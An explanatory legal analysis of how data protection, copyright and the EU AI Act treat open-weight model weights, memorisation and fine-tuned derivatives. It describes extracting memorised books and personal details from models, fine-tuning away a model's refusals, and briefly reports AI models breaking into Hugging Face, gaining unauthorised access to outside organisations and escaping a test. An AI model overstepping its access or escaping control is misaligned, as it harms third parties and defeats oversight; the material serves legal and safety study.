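Suppose Alder's training text included a customer database that hackers had stolen and posted online, and that an authority has publicly found the training unlawful. A private hospital then downloads the weights, fine-tunes them on its patients' discharge letters and uses the resulting model to draft new ones.

In Hamburg's view, the download doesn't matter under data protection law, so the hospital can keep Alder on its server and isn't responsible for the developer's violation.

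Under the EDPB's approach, the hospital first has to find out whether Alder is anonymous. If the developer has published convincing evidence that it is, the hospital can use it despite the unlawful training. If not, the hospital is processing the stolen customer data by keeping the file, and needs its own legal basis. It can hardly claim ignorance, since the data came from a breach and the authority's finding is public. If it relies on legitimate interest, the board would let it count in its favor any filters or access limits that the developer imposed and the hospital cannot bypass, but a downloaded model has almost none. The hospital's position is weak, though the board does not say it must stop using the model.

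Both approaches require a legal basis for the fine-tuning, because the hospital is now processing patients' letters. Hamburg recommends using as little personal data as possible and preferring synthetic letters where they are good enough. The approaches differ again after training. If Hamburg's reasoning is right, the fine-tuned weights contain no patient data in the legal sense, so sending them to a clinic in another city would not count as sending patient data. This is uncomfortable because the commissioner acknowledges that fine-tuned models in particular have been known to reproduce their training data. Under the EDPB's approach, the hospital has become a developer and has to test its own model, which might memorise, for example, the letter of a patient with a rare disease.

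The two approaches differ less once the system is in use. If it puts a false diagnosis in a patient's letter, the patient can demand a correction under either approach. If a woman whose details were in the stolen database asks the hospital to erase them, Hamburg would have the hospital deal with her data in the system's inputs and outputs, perhaps by filtering her name. The EDPB's approach could extend her request to the weights, but the hospital has no way to find her details among 100 billion numbers. In *AI and GDPR*, the CNIL accepts that cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulty may sometimes justify refusing such a request, so in practice she may get a filter under either approach.

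### Open release

A filter helps her only at the hospital. Thousands of other people may have downloaded Alder, and no provider checks what their copies produce.

This weakens Hamburg's argument about effort. The company that hosts a model can notice someone sending it 25 million queries and block them. A person with the weights can send the same queries on a private machine, train the model to stop withholding private details, and read the probability it assigns to every possible next token. It is also harder to argue that someone running their own copy is illegally breaking through a protection. They still lack the training data that researchers use to confirm what they have recovered, but a stalker who extracts an address can check it by going there and looking at the name on the door.

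Hamburg's main argument is that tokens and their relations never relate to a person, so it does not depend on how easily someone can extract an address from a model. But it implies that a model that recited a thousand people's addresses on request would contain no personal data, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the law.

Hamburg's approach has a practical advantage, though. It gives duties to organisations that can carry them out, such as a hospital that can filter its own system, without making every university with a copy of the weights a controller of millions of strangers' personal data. But it fails where no such organisation exists. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, so a private individual who runs Alder out of curiosity may have no duties.

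The EDPB's approach is most useful before publication. A developer who plans to release the weights must allow for an unknown number of people trying to extract personal data by unknown methods, and cannot rely on filters that downloaders will not use. The safest course is to remove personal data before training, much as filtering dangerous biology out of the training text protected a model better than teaching it to refuse.

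The EDPB's approach also has problems once a model has been published. Because authorities must consider current technology, a model that counted as anonymous at release could lose that status if somebody invents a better attack, and by then there may be thousands of copies. An authority can order the developer to delete the model. The GDPR generally requires a controller that erases data to tell those who received it, but the developer of an open-weight model rarely knows who they are. The hospital would keep its copy until an authority dealt with the hospital separately.

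The CNIL has built a tool, Genmod, that could help with tracing. In *Open source AI project*, Berkouk and Charles (2025) explain that personal data in a published model is likely to carry over to models derived from it, and then to models derived from those. They proposed a family tree of the models on Hugging Face so that people could find out which ones might contain their data. Genmod appeared in November 2025, and the CNIL announced a new version in *AI: the CNIL updates its traceability tool* (2026). It can show which published models descend from Alder, but it cannot find the hospital's version, which the hospital never uploaded.

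The CNIL has been slower to settle what each party must do. It promised recommendations on non-anonymous models and on open source for the second half of 2025, but in its January 2026 guidance it still described the document on these duties as upcoming.

### Personal data for one holder but not for another

A 2025 judgment casts doubt on how Hamburg and the EDPB both ask whether a model contains personal data, as if the answer were the same for everyone who has the model. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them about this. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions,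 agreed with them, but a lower court annulled its decision.

In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the CJEU set that judgment aside and sent the case back. It ruled on three points that matter for models:

- A personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who holds it, so the supervisor did not have to examine the content, purpose or effects of the comments to show that they related to their authors.
- Data with codes in place of names is not personal data for everyone in all cases. If the recipient really cannot identify the people, it may not be personal data for that recipient.
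- The SRB's duty to inform people depended on what the SRB itself could identify when it collected the comments, regardless of what Deloitte could do later.

The case arose under the separate data protection rules for EU institutions and was not about AI. The second point could still help the hospital. The EDPB considers what the controller "or another person" could do, but the hospital might now argue that only its own abilities count and that it cannot realistically extract the customer data.

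That argument has limits. Deloitte had comments without names and no key to the codes, but if Alder outputs a customer's name and address, the hospital needs no key to identify the customer. The ruling fits better where a model reveals a detail that only someone with the original records could connect to a person. Under the third point, Alder's developer could not avoid its duty to inform people by arguing that later users wouldn't recognise them. The first point is a difficulty for Hamburg's reasoning, which looked for a targeted link between the data and a person, though an opinion in a readable comment is still different from a number in a model.

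The European Commission tried to write the relative view into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under its Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package of changes to EU digital law, information would not necessarily have been personal data for one organisation just because another could identify the person. The law firm Legance (2026) points out that the same dataset could then be personal data for one company and not for another. For an open-weight model, an authority might have to check whether each organisation with a copy could identify people before knowing whether the GDPR applied.

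The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in February 2026, arguing that it went against the Court's case law and would considerably narrow the concept of personal data. That month, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a leaked draft from the member states' negotiations removed the new definition. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their common position on October 21. They kept the existing definition and added standards for replacing names with codes, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Parliament still had to agree on its own position before the institutions could negotiate a final text, so the existing definition remains in force.

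Another part of the package could matter more to developers. The campaign group noyb, in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026), objects that the member states' text would generally treat companies as having an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data for AI. People could still object in specific cases, but noyb notes that they already have this right. White describes the same part more mildly, as clarifying the legal basis for training and the need for safeguards. If noyb is right about its effect, authorities would find fewer models unlawfully trained and have fewer occasions to order their deletion. Developers would still have to show that a model was anonymous before anyone could treat its weights as outside the GDPR.

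## Courts in Munich and London on copies inside weights

Copyright law raises a version of the question that divided Hamburg and the EDPB. If a model's weights contain a copy of a song, anyone who stores or publishes the weights also stores or publishes the song. If they contain only patterns, the songwriter can object to the training and the outputs but not to the weights themselves. Two courts ruled on this a week apart in November 2025. A regional court in Munich found copies of song lyrics in two OpenAI models, while the High Court in London found no copies of Getty Images' photographs in the image generator Stable Diffusion. The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts had very different evidence.

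### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, a German society that manages songwriters' rights, sued OpenAI over nine songs. According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for the words of each song, then for the chorus or a verse. The chatbot did not search the web, so the text had to come from the model. The answers contained large parts of five songs and a recognisable part of the other four. The chatbot gave the first four lines (15 words) of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" correctly and made up other parts.

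OpenAI argued that its models contain only patterns learned from the whole training set, and that GEMA had provoked the outputs. To show how a user can provoke such outputs, it presented a riddle of 13 questions whose answers, strung together, made lines from two of the songs. One answer was another word for "without breath", and another was six times six. The court thought the riddle helped GEMA, because OpenAI had needed elaborate steering to get a few lines, while GEMA's short questions had supplied none of the text. It also thought the lyrics were too long and complex for the model to have produced them by chance.

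Under German case law, a reproduction is any physical fixation of a work that people can perceive, directly or with the help of a device. The Munich court held that memorised lyrics meet this definition. An MP3 file is a copy even though it discards much of the original recording, and so is a JPEG file that scatters the information about a picture throughout the file. GEMA therefore did not have to identify which weights hold a song's lyrics, and the court did not decide exactly how memorisation works. It would find a copy even if recovering the text required full access to the model's parameters, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has.

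OpenAI also relied on the European exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them automatically. The court applied the exception to the copies a developer makes while assembling its training text, but not to lyrics that remain in the finished model, because those serve no further analysis. It also said that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all.

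The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and, separately, in its outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It refused a six-month transition period. OpenAI had known of the complaint for a year and, by its own account, could have trained a new model in half that time. The court also found OpenAI negligent, because researchers had shown in 2021 that GPT-2 could output more than 600 passages of its training data word for word.

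Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court. In July 2026, the lower court took the same position against Suno, a music generator, and ordered the company to stop storing six musical works, or parts of them, "in the form of parameters" on German territory (LG München I, 2026).

### What Getty did not argue

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, first brought a much broader case against Stability AI than the one the High Court decided. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains that Getty dropped its claim about training because the training had no link to the United Kingdom. It dropped its copyright claim about outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts.

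The remaining claim was about the model itself. British law forbids importing an article that is an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them in Britain would have infringed its copyright. According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty did not contend that Stable Diffusion stored any of its photographs.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so a file of weights could qualify. But she held that an article that has never contained a copy cannot be an infringing copy. She found on the evidence that training on the photographs had changed the weights without storing copies in them, and concluded that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025).

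Getty did win a small part of its trade mark claim, which concerned generated images that carried its marks. Keeling's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* reports that the judge held Stability responsible for those images, rather than the user who typed the prompt. The Munich court similarly held OpenAI responsible for what its chatbot produces in response to simple prompts, though a user who deliberately provokes an output may become responsible for it.

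In December 2025 Smith allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Tobitt (2025) reports that the court saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" and for software more generally. The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, British law could be stricter than the Munich ruling in one respect, because a model could count as an infringing copy due to how its developer made it, even if nobody could recover a picture from it.

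### How a model memorises a text

A passage that appears only once in the training text usually has little lasting effect on the weights. If it appears on hundreds of websites, the small adjustments add up, and the model may assign nearly all the probability to the original wording. Larger models memorise more. Repetition does not fully explain memorisation, and researchers cannot yet predict which passages a model will retain.

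To test for memorisation, researchers usually give a model the first half of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues with exactly the second half. They normally report an average over many random passages. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word. An average is of little use to a court, which has to decide about a particular song or book.

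Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore measured individual books. They took 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

p = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

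The researchers could read these probabilities from a single run, without generating thousands of answers and counting the matches. They repeated the calculation, starting ten characters further into the book each time, until they reached the end. For *The Great Gatsby*, this gave about 27,000 overlapping passages.

They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. This is a demanding standard, because a model that gives each correct token a 90% probability has a 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% chance of producing 50 in a row. Reaching 0.1% takes an average of about 87% per token.

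To check that the method did not count lucky guesses as memorisation, the researchers tested it on models that could not have memorised the book in question. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, and from one such book the model reproduced only widely quoted passages, including lines from the Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. The researchers also tested Meta's Llama models on books published after the models were trained. For one novel, no passage reached a trillionth of the threshold except the copyright notice and popular quotations.

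### *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*

The team tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. They chose half the books at random and picked the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. The table compares the first *Harry Potter* novel with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. Each figure is the share of the book's text covered by passages that the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

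| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

All three models were trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data does not determine whether a model has memorised it. Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*. Developers' choices also affect memorisation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist* by the 0.1% standard, compared with 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for a Qwen model of similar size.

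The amount of text in the prompt also affects how much can be extracted. The team could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of the novel in each prompt, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. A low score can therefore mean that the prompts were too short.

This would be an impractical way to pirate a novel, because the prompts themselves contain so much of it. For *Harry Potter*, the team found a much easier method. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had software search for the most probable continuation, feeding the model's output back to it. The only other text they supplied was chapter headings, which they inserted when the model would otherwise have stopped. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. In more recent work, they report that this kind of search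 can often recover a passage nearly word for word in one attempt, even where the probability calculation suggests it would take a thousand.

### Something between nothing and everything

These measurements are hard to reconcile with the claim that weights contain only patterns of language. The opening characters of *Harry Potter* do not contain the information in the other 304 pages, so it must come from the weights. In *Do LLMs actually store data?* (2025), the law firm Simmons & Simmons objected to the Munich ruling, arguing that an MP3 file always plays the same recording, whereas a language model produces its text by chance. But the weights always give the same probabilities for the same input. The randomness comes from the software that picks a token afterwards, and Cooper and colleagues removed it by searching for the most probable text.

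The evidence also contradicts the opposite claim, that a model is a compressed library of everything in its training data. On average, Cooper and colleagues could extract only about 0.6% of random passages in Books3 from Llama 3.1 70B. Developers can therefore call memorisation a rare bug, even though the team could extract nearly all of Orwell's *1984*. Cooper and colleagues argue that this variation makes class actions difficult, because one author's book may be in the weights while another's is not, and sometimes two books by the same author differ in this way.

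The books are an imperfect guide to how models memorise personal data. A private person's address usually appears on far fewer websites than *Harry Potter*, which makes memorisation less likely. But an address is also short, which makes it easier to reproduce in full. If a model gives each correct token a 90% probability, it will output a 12-token address correctly about 28% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a 50-token passage. Short details are also easier to guess, so a correct answer is weaker evidence that the model has memorised anything. Nolte and colleagues cite GPT-J, an older open-weight model that could complete a sentence with the surname of the US president. They argue that a model from which someone can retrieve such facts is itself personal data. They chose a very public person to avoid exposing a private one, so their example is little evidence of how often models memorise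 ordinary people's details.

Hamburg's thesis that language models in general contain no personal data looks weaker after the Munich ruling and Cooper's results, since both indicate that a model file can contain text even when none of it is readable there. The EDPB's approach of testing each model fits the evidence better.

### Hosting, downloading and filtering

Under the Munich court's reasoning, a company that keeps a model containing protected lyrics on a server in Germany is copying them. The decision binds only the parties, but the same reasoning would apply to a German university that downloads an open-weight model containing the lyrics. A model hub may also face liability, because the order against Suno forbids making the works public in Germany by offering a model that contains them or a music generator built on such a model.

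According to Hogan Lovells, Britain's High Court found no liability for copies of Stable Diffusion that people downloaded from websites abroad. Someone who imports Llama 3.1 70B has more reason for caution, because Smith's conclusion depended on her finding that Stable Diffusion's weights stored no copy, and she accepted that an intangible article could be an infringing one. A publisher with evidence like Cooper's could argue that Llama's weights do store a copy, an argument Getty didn't make about Stable Diffusion.

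An output filter removes the copyright problem only if the weights contain no copy. After Stability blocked the disputed prompts, Getty dropped its claim about outputs, and the London court found nothing unlawful in the weights. In the Munich case, a perfect filter would let OpenAI comply with the order on outputs, but the lyrics would remain in the model. GEMA made the same argument against Suno, saying the company's safeguards addressed what users receive but not memorisation.

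OpenAI can obtain a licence or train a new model without the lyrics. OpenAI might also keep the weights on servers outside Germany and filter what German users receive, because the ruling concerns copies in Germany. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because every download in Germany makes a new copy there with no filter on its outputs. Cooper and colleagues expect a similar imbalance in American copyright law if courts treat weights as copies, and see no good policy reason for it. But they would not give open-weight developers blanket protection, because a developer can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training text.

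The EU's highest court may soon rule on AI outputs in case C-250/25, which concerns Google's Gemini (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable for responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Such a ruling would give chatbot companies a reason to filter their outputs.

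It would do little about weights that people already have. Users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from Hugging Face 105,029 times in May 2025 alone.

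## The EU AI Act on models, systems and those who modify them

Data protection and copyright law apply to a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data or copyrighted work. The EU AI Act applies whether or not a model has memorised such material. It places duties on companies that put a capable model on the European market, and separate duties on those who build AI systems or use them in their business. It mostly does not regulate people between these two groups, who download a model and modify it.

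### Duties on models

The Act's rules on models cover "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be used in many different products. The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops or commissions such a model and places it on the EU market under their own name. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission counts uploading a model to a public hub as placing it on the market, just like offering it through an API. The developer who uploads the model, rather than the hub, is the provider.

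The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text of the basic duties. A provider has to:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build the model into their products enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect authors who have reserved their rights;
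- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. These duties are about information, and none of them limits a model's capabilities or who may download it.

Article 55 places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which comes with the most advanced abilities and could do widespread damage to public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks that their development, release or use could create. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the computers they run on. The Commission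 counts it as a serious incident if someone steals a model's weights or if the model copies its own weights out.

The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since Alder's developer can estimate training compute from the planned numbers of parameters and tokens, it would have to send the notice before training began. It could argue that Alder, at 1.2 × 10²⁵, isn't among the most advanced models. The Commission accepts that the standard for "most advanced" changes over time, and it considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so this argument gets easier to make as other companies' models grow. But Alder's safeguards would not exempt the developer, because the Commission treats safeguards only as a way of fulfilling the duties. This is sensible for a model whose safeguards a downloader can remove.

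The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after its scientific panel raises an alert.

### Free and open-source release

If a model is below the level of systemic risk, a developer who publishes it under a free and open-source licence has fewer duties than one who keeps it on a server. The developer need not write documentation for authorities or other companies, or appoint an EU representative. The Commission's reasons are that open models help research and economic growth, and that publishing the weights, architecture and instructions for use already makes a model fairly transparent. The copyright policy and training summary remain compulsory, because outsiders can learn little from the weights about the text used to train the model.

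Many open-weight models do not qualify. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A ban on commercial use disqualifies it, as does a clause requiring companies to negotiate a separate licence once they have enough users. Charging for the model or collecting downloaders' personal data for anything except security also disqualifies it. The Commission does allow a developer to check who its users are, provided it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. The developer may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, if the restriction is proportionate.

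The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so Alder's developer would have every duty in Articles 53 and 55 even under the most permissive licence. The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that outsiders who can inspect a model need less paperwork about it. That reasoning does not extend to systemic risk, because the ability to inspect a model does not show whether it could help someone attack a power grid, and does not prevent them from using it to do so.

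The Act does not forbid developers from publishing such a model or impose stricter duties on those who do. The developer must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and convince the Commission that it is. The duty to protect the weights from theft fits this situation oddly, because the developer may then publish them.

A developer can avoid these duties by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU in its terms. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider, which then has all the duties for a model it did not train. The company would probably not get the open-source exemption, because a licence that excludes Europeans could hardly count as free and open-source.

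### Duties on systems

The Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring and reading employees' emotions at work. The newest ban, on systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026. A larger group of systems counts as high-risk, including software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. The Act also requires transparency for certain systems. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that chatbots have to tell people they are talking to a machine, and that artificial pictures, video and audio need a label and a machine-readable mark.

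Because these duties depend on how the system is used, they apply regardless of where the model came from. A firm that sorts job applications with a downloaded copy of Alder has the same system duties as one that uses Alder through an API. If Alder's developer itself sells a product that sorts job applications, it has both the model duties and the system duties.

The Act also has a test for changes to a high-risk system, which Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues describe in a study for the Commission's research centre, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025). A change is a "substantial modification", and requires a new assessment, if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Even a tiny change can qualify, because the test is based on the change's effect rather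 than the effort behind it.

That test is hard to apply to general-purpose models because they have no intended purpose. The Act's recitals mention that fine-tuning a model may produce a new one, but the Act does not specify when it does.

### The one-third test

The Commission filled this gap in its guidelines. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical indicator, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

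For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula from the first section gives:

- original training: 6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations
- one third of that: 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations
- fine-tuning on one billion tokens: 6 × (400 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations

The fine-tuning is 5,000 times too small to meet the threshold, even though a billion tokens is about ten thousand novels at 100,000 tokens each. The number of parameters appears in both calculations and cancels out, so for ordinary further training the test compares amounts of text. The modifier would have to train this model on more than five trillion tokens to become a provider.

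The Commission intended model size to cancel out. The same fine-tuning takes more computation on a large model than on a small one, and the Commission did not want a fixed threshold to cover people merely because they had chosen a large model.

Modifiers who can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. For the 400-billion-parameter model, this substitute corresponds to about 1.4 trillion tokens. Modifiers therefore face a stricter test when the developer keeps its figure secret, but the cutoff is still far too high to catch ordinary fine-tuning.

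Someone who crosses the threshold by modifying a model without systemic risk has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the consultation draft with the final text, notes that the Commission kept the one-third threshold but made explicit that it applies only to those who modify someone else's model. However the original developer changes its model after the main training run, the result is still the same model, and the developer's duties continue throughout the model's life.

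The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has promised to revise them when experience requires. Their official page lists only the July 2025 version.

### What the test leaves out

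The stranger who trained Alder to stop refusing requests used far less than a third of the model's original training compute, yet a safety regulator would want to know about this change more than any other. California's lawmakers also tried a compute test for modified models.

Some larger changes also fall below the one-third test. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the systemic-risk threshold, and another company modifies it using 2 × 10²⁴ more. The Commission's rules count the computation used to produce the original weights, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the model should now count as having systemic risk. But the second company added only 22% of the original amount, so it isn't a provider under the one-third test, and the first company did not make the change. It is unclear who would have to notify the Commission.

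Successive modifications raise a similar problem. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the computation used to train the model they received, none of them crosses the threshold, but the last version has about 2.2 times the original amount.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger one, creates another gap. The developer need not count the computation that went into the stronger model, so the smaller model may stay below a threshold that the stronger one far exceeds. The power to designate models could help, at least if the Commission knows that the smaller model exists.

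Some people would be outside the Act at any threshold, because it covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they are free. A company that gives a model away to attract customers is engaged in commercial activity, but an anonymous hobbyist who uploads an altered Alder may not be.

### The Commission's reasons

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its criterion, which it calls primarily forward-looking because modifiers may use more computation in future. It argues that a modification on this scale probably changes the model enough to interest authorities and other companies, and probably uses enough new data to justify a copyright policy and a training summary. In the FAQ, it adds that the vast majority of developers should be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden.

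The argument for a high compute threshold is reasonable as it applies to small firms. A clinic that adapts a model to its own terminology should not have to write the kind of risk assessment expected of a frontier laboratory. But removing a model's refusals takes less computation than the clinic's adaptation, so any threshold low enough to cover the person who does it would also cover the clinic.

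The Commission's last reason is that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change a model's systemic risk, so the modifier should take over responsibility. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications. On this reading, Alder's developer must consider before publication that strangers will strip out the refusals, and count the result among Alder's own risks. OpenAI did roughly this before releasing gpt-oss, when it trained a version of it to be as harmful as possible.

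That puts the duty on the party that can still do something about the danger, which is the best defence of the one-third test. It is less certain that developers can fulfil the duty. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. Testing the attacks a developer thinks of helps, but others may find attacks it did not test.

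The guidelines leave the Commission some room to act against small modifiers, because the underlying principle refers to a significant change in systemic risk and the one-third figure is only "indicative". Someone who removed a model's refusals to help with biological attacks might cause such a change with very little computation. However, according to the FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third. The Commission would have trouble fining somebody who had relied on that.

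### Measuring behaviour instead

If computation is a poor sign of danger, an alternative is to test the modified model. Pacchiardi and colleagues develop two ways to do this.

One compares the two models' abilities. A tester scores each model in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences:

d = |C₁ − C′₁| + |C₂ − C′₂| + |C₃ − C′₃| + |C₄ − C′₄|

Here C₁ to C₄ are the original model's scores and C′₁ to C′₄ are the modified model's. If d passes a set limit, the law could treat the modified model as new. If the law always compared the latest version with the first, small changes in the same direction would add up and eventually pass the limit, which would deal with the three companies above.

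The other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions and corrects for coincidence. Suppose each model answers 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Two unrelated models would still choose the same option about 65% of the time: 0.8 × 0.8 for both being right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 for both making the same mistake. If the two models actually agree on 95% of the questions, their similarity is

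(0.95 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.86

where 1 means that they always agree and 0 that they agree no more than unrelated models would. The full version of the measure uses the probabilities that each model gives to every option.

Pacchiardi and colleagues lean towards comparing abilities, since breadth is what makes a model general-purpose. They acknowledge that this would miss a model that improved at only a few specific tasks. It would also miss the altered Alder, because a model that has lost its refusals still has the same knowledge, so d would be close to zero. They suggest adding a profile of the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do as opposed to what it can do, but leave that for later work. Comparing answers detects narrow changes better, provided the tester has chosen questions from the right field.

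They set no limit for either method, which they consider a matter for policymakers. A good test of behaviour would sort modifications better than counting operations does. It would be most useful for companies that sell modified models under their own name, since they can be found and have something to lose. Someone who anonymously uploads a model stripped of its safeguards will not run the test and may ignore any resulting duties.

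### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are brief, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns them into concrete commitments. Developers of models with systemic risk can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, whether they publish the weights or host the model themselves. The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep their commitments, and may reduce a fine because of them. A developer that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance another way, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and should expect more questions. A developer that signs only some chapters gets these benefits only for those chapters.

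The signatory must set out its approach in a Safety and Security Framework, and Commitment 8 of the Code covers the people who carry it out. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The framework must describe who holds each responsibility. Those people need enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the signatory must promote a healthy attitude to risk among them.

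An open-weight developer has to do most of this work before release. Afterwards, the person responsible for Alder's risk can still watch for reports of misuse and use what they learn when deciding whether to publish the next model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The model duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or take a model off the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in summer 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

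Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, presumably including Llama 3.1 70B, have longer, until August 2027, to comply. The Commission does not require them to retrain a model or make it unlearn something if doing so is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, as long as they disclose and justify the omission.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, reports that they went to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish blog post by TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than thirty and describes two lines of inquiry, one into the safety of the most advanced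 models and one into copyright and transparency.

The most prominent cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, a Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026, summarising Euronews) reports that the AI Office questioned both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Anthropic's case involved a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

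Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion could apply to an agent that escaped from a test.

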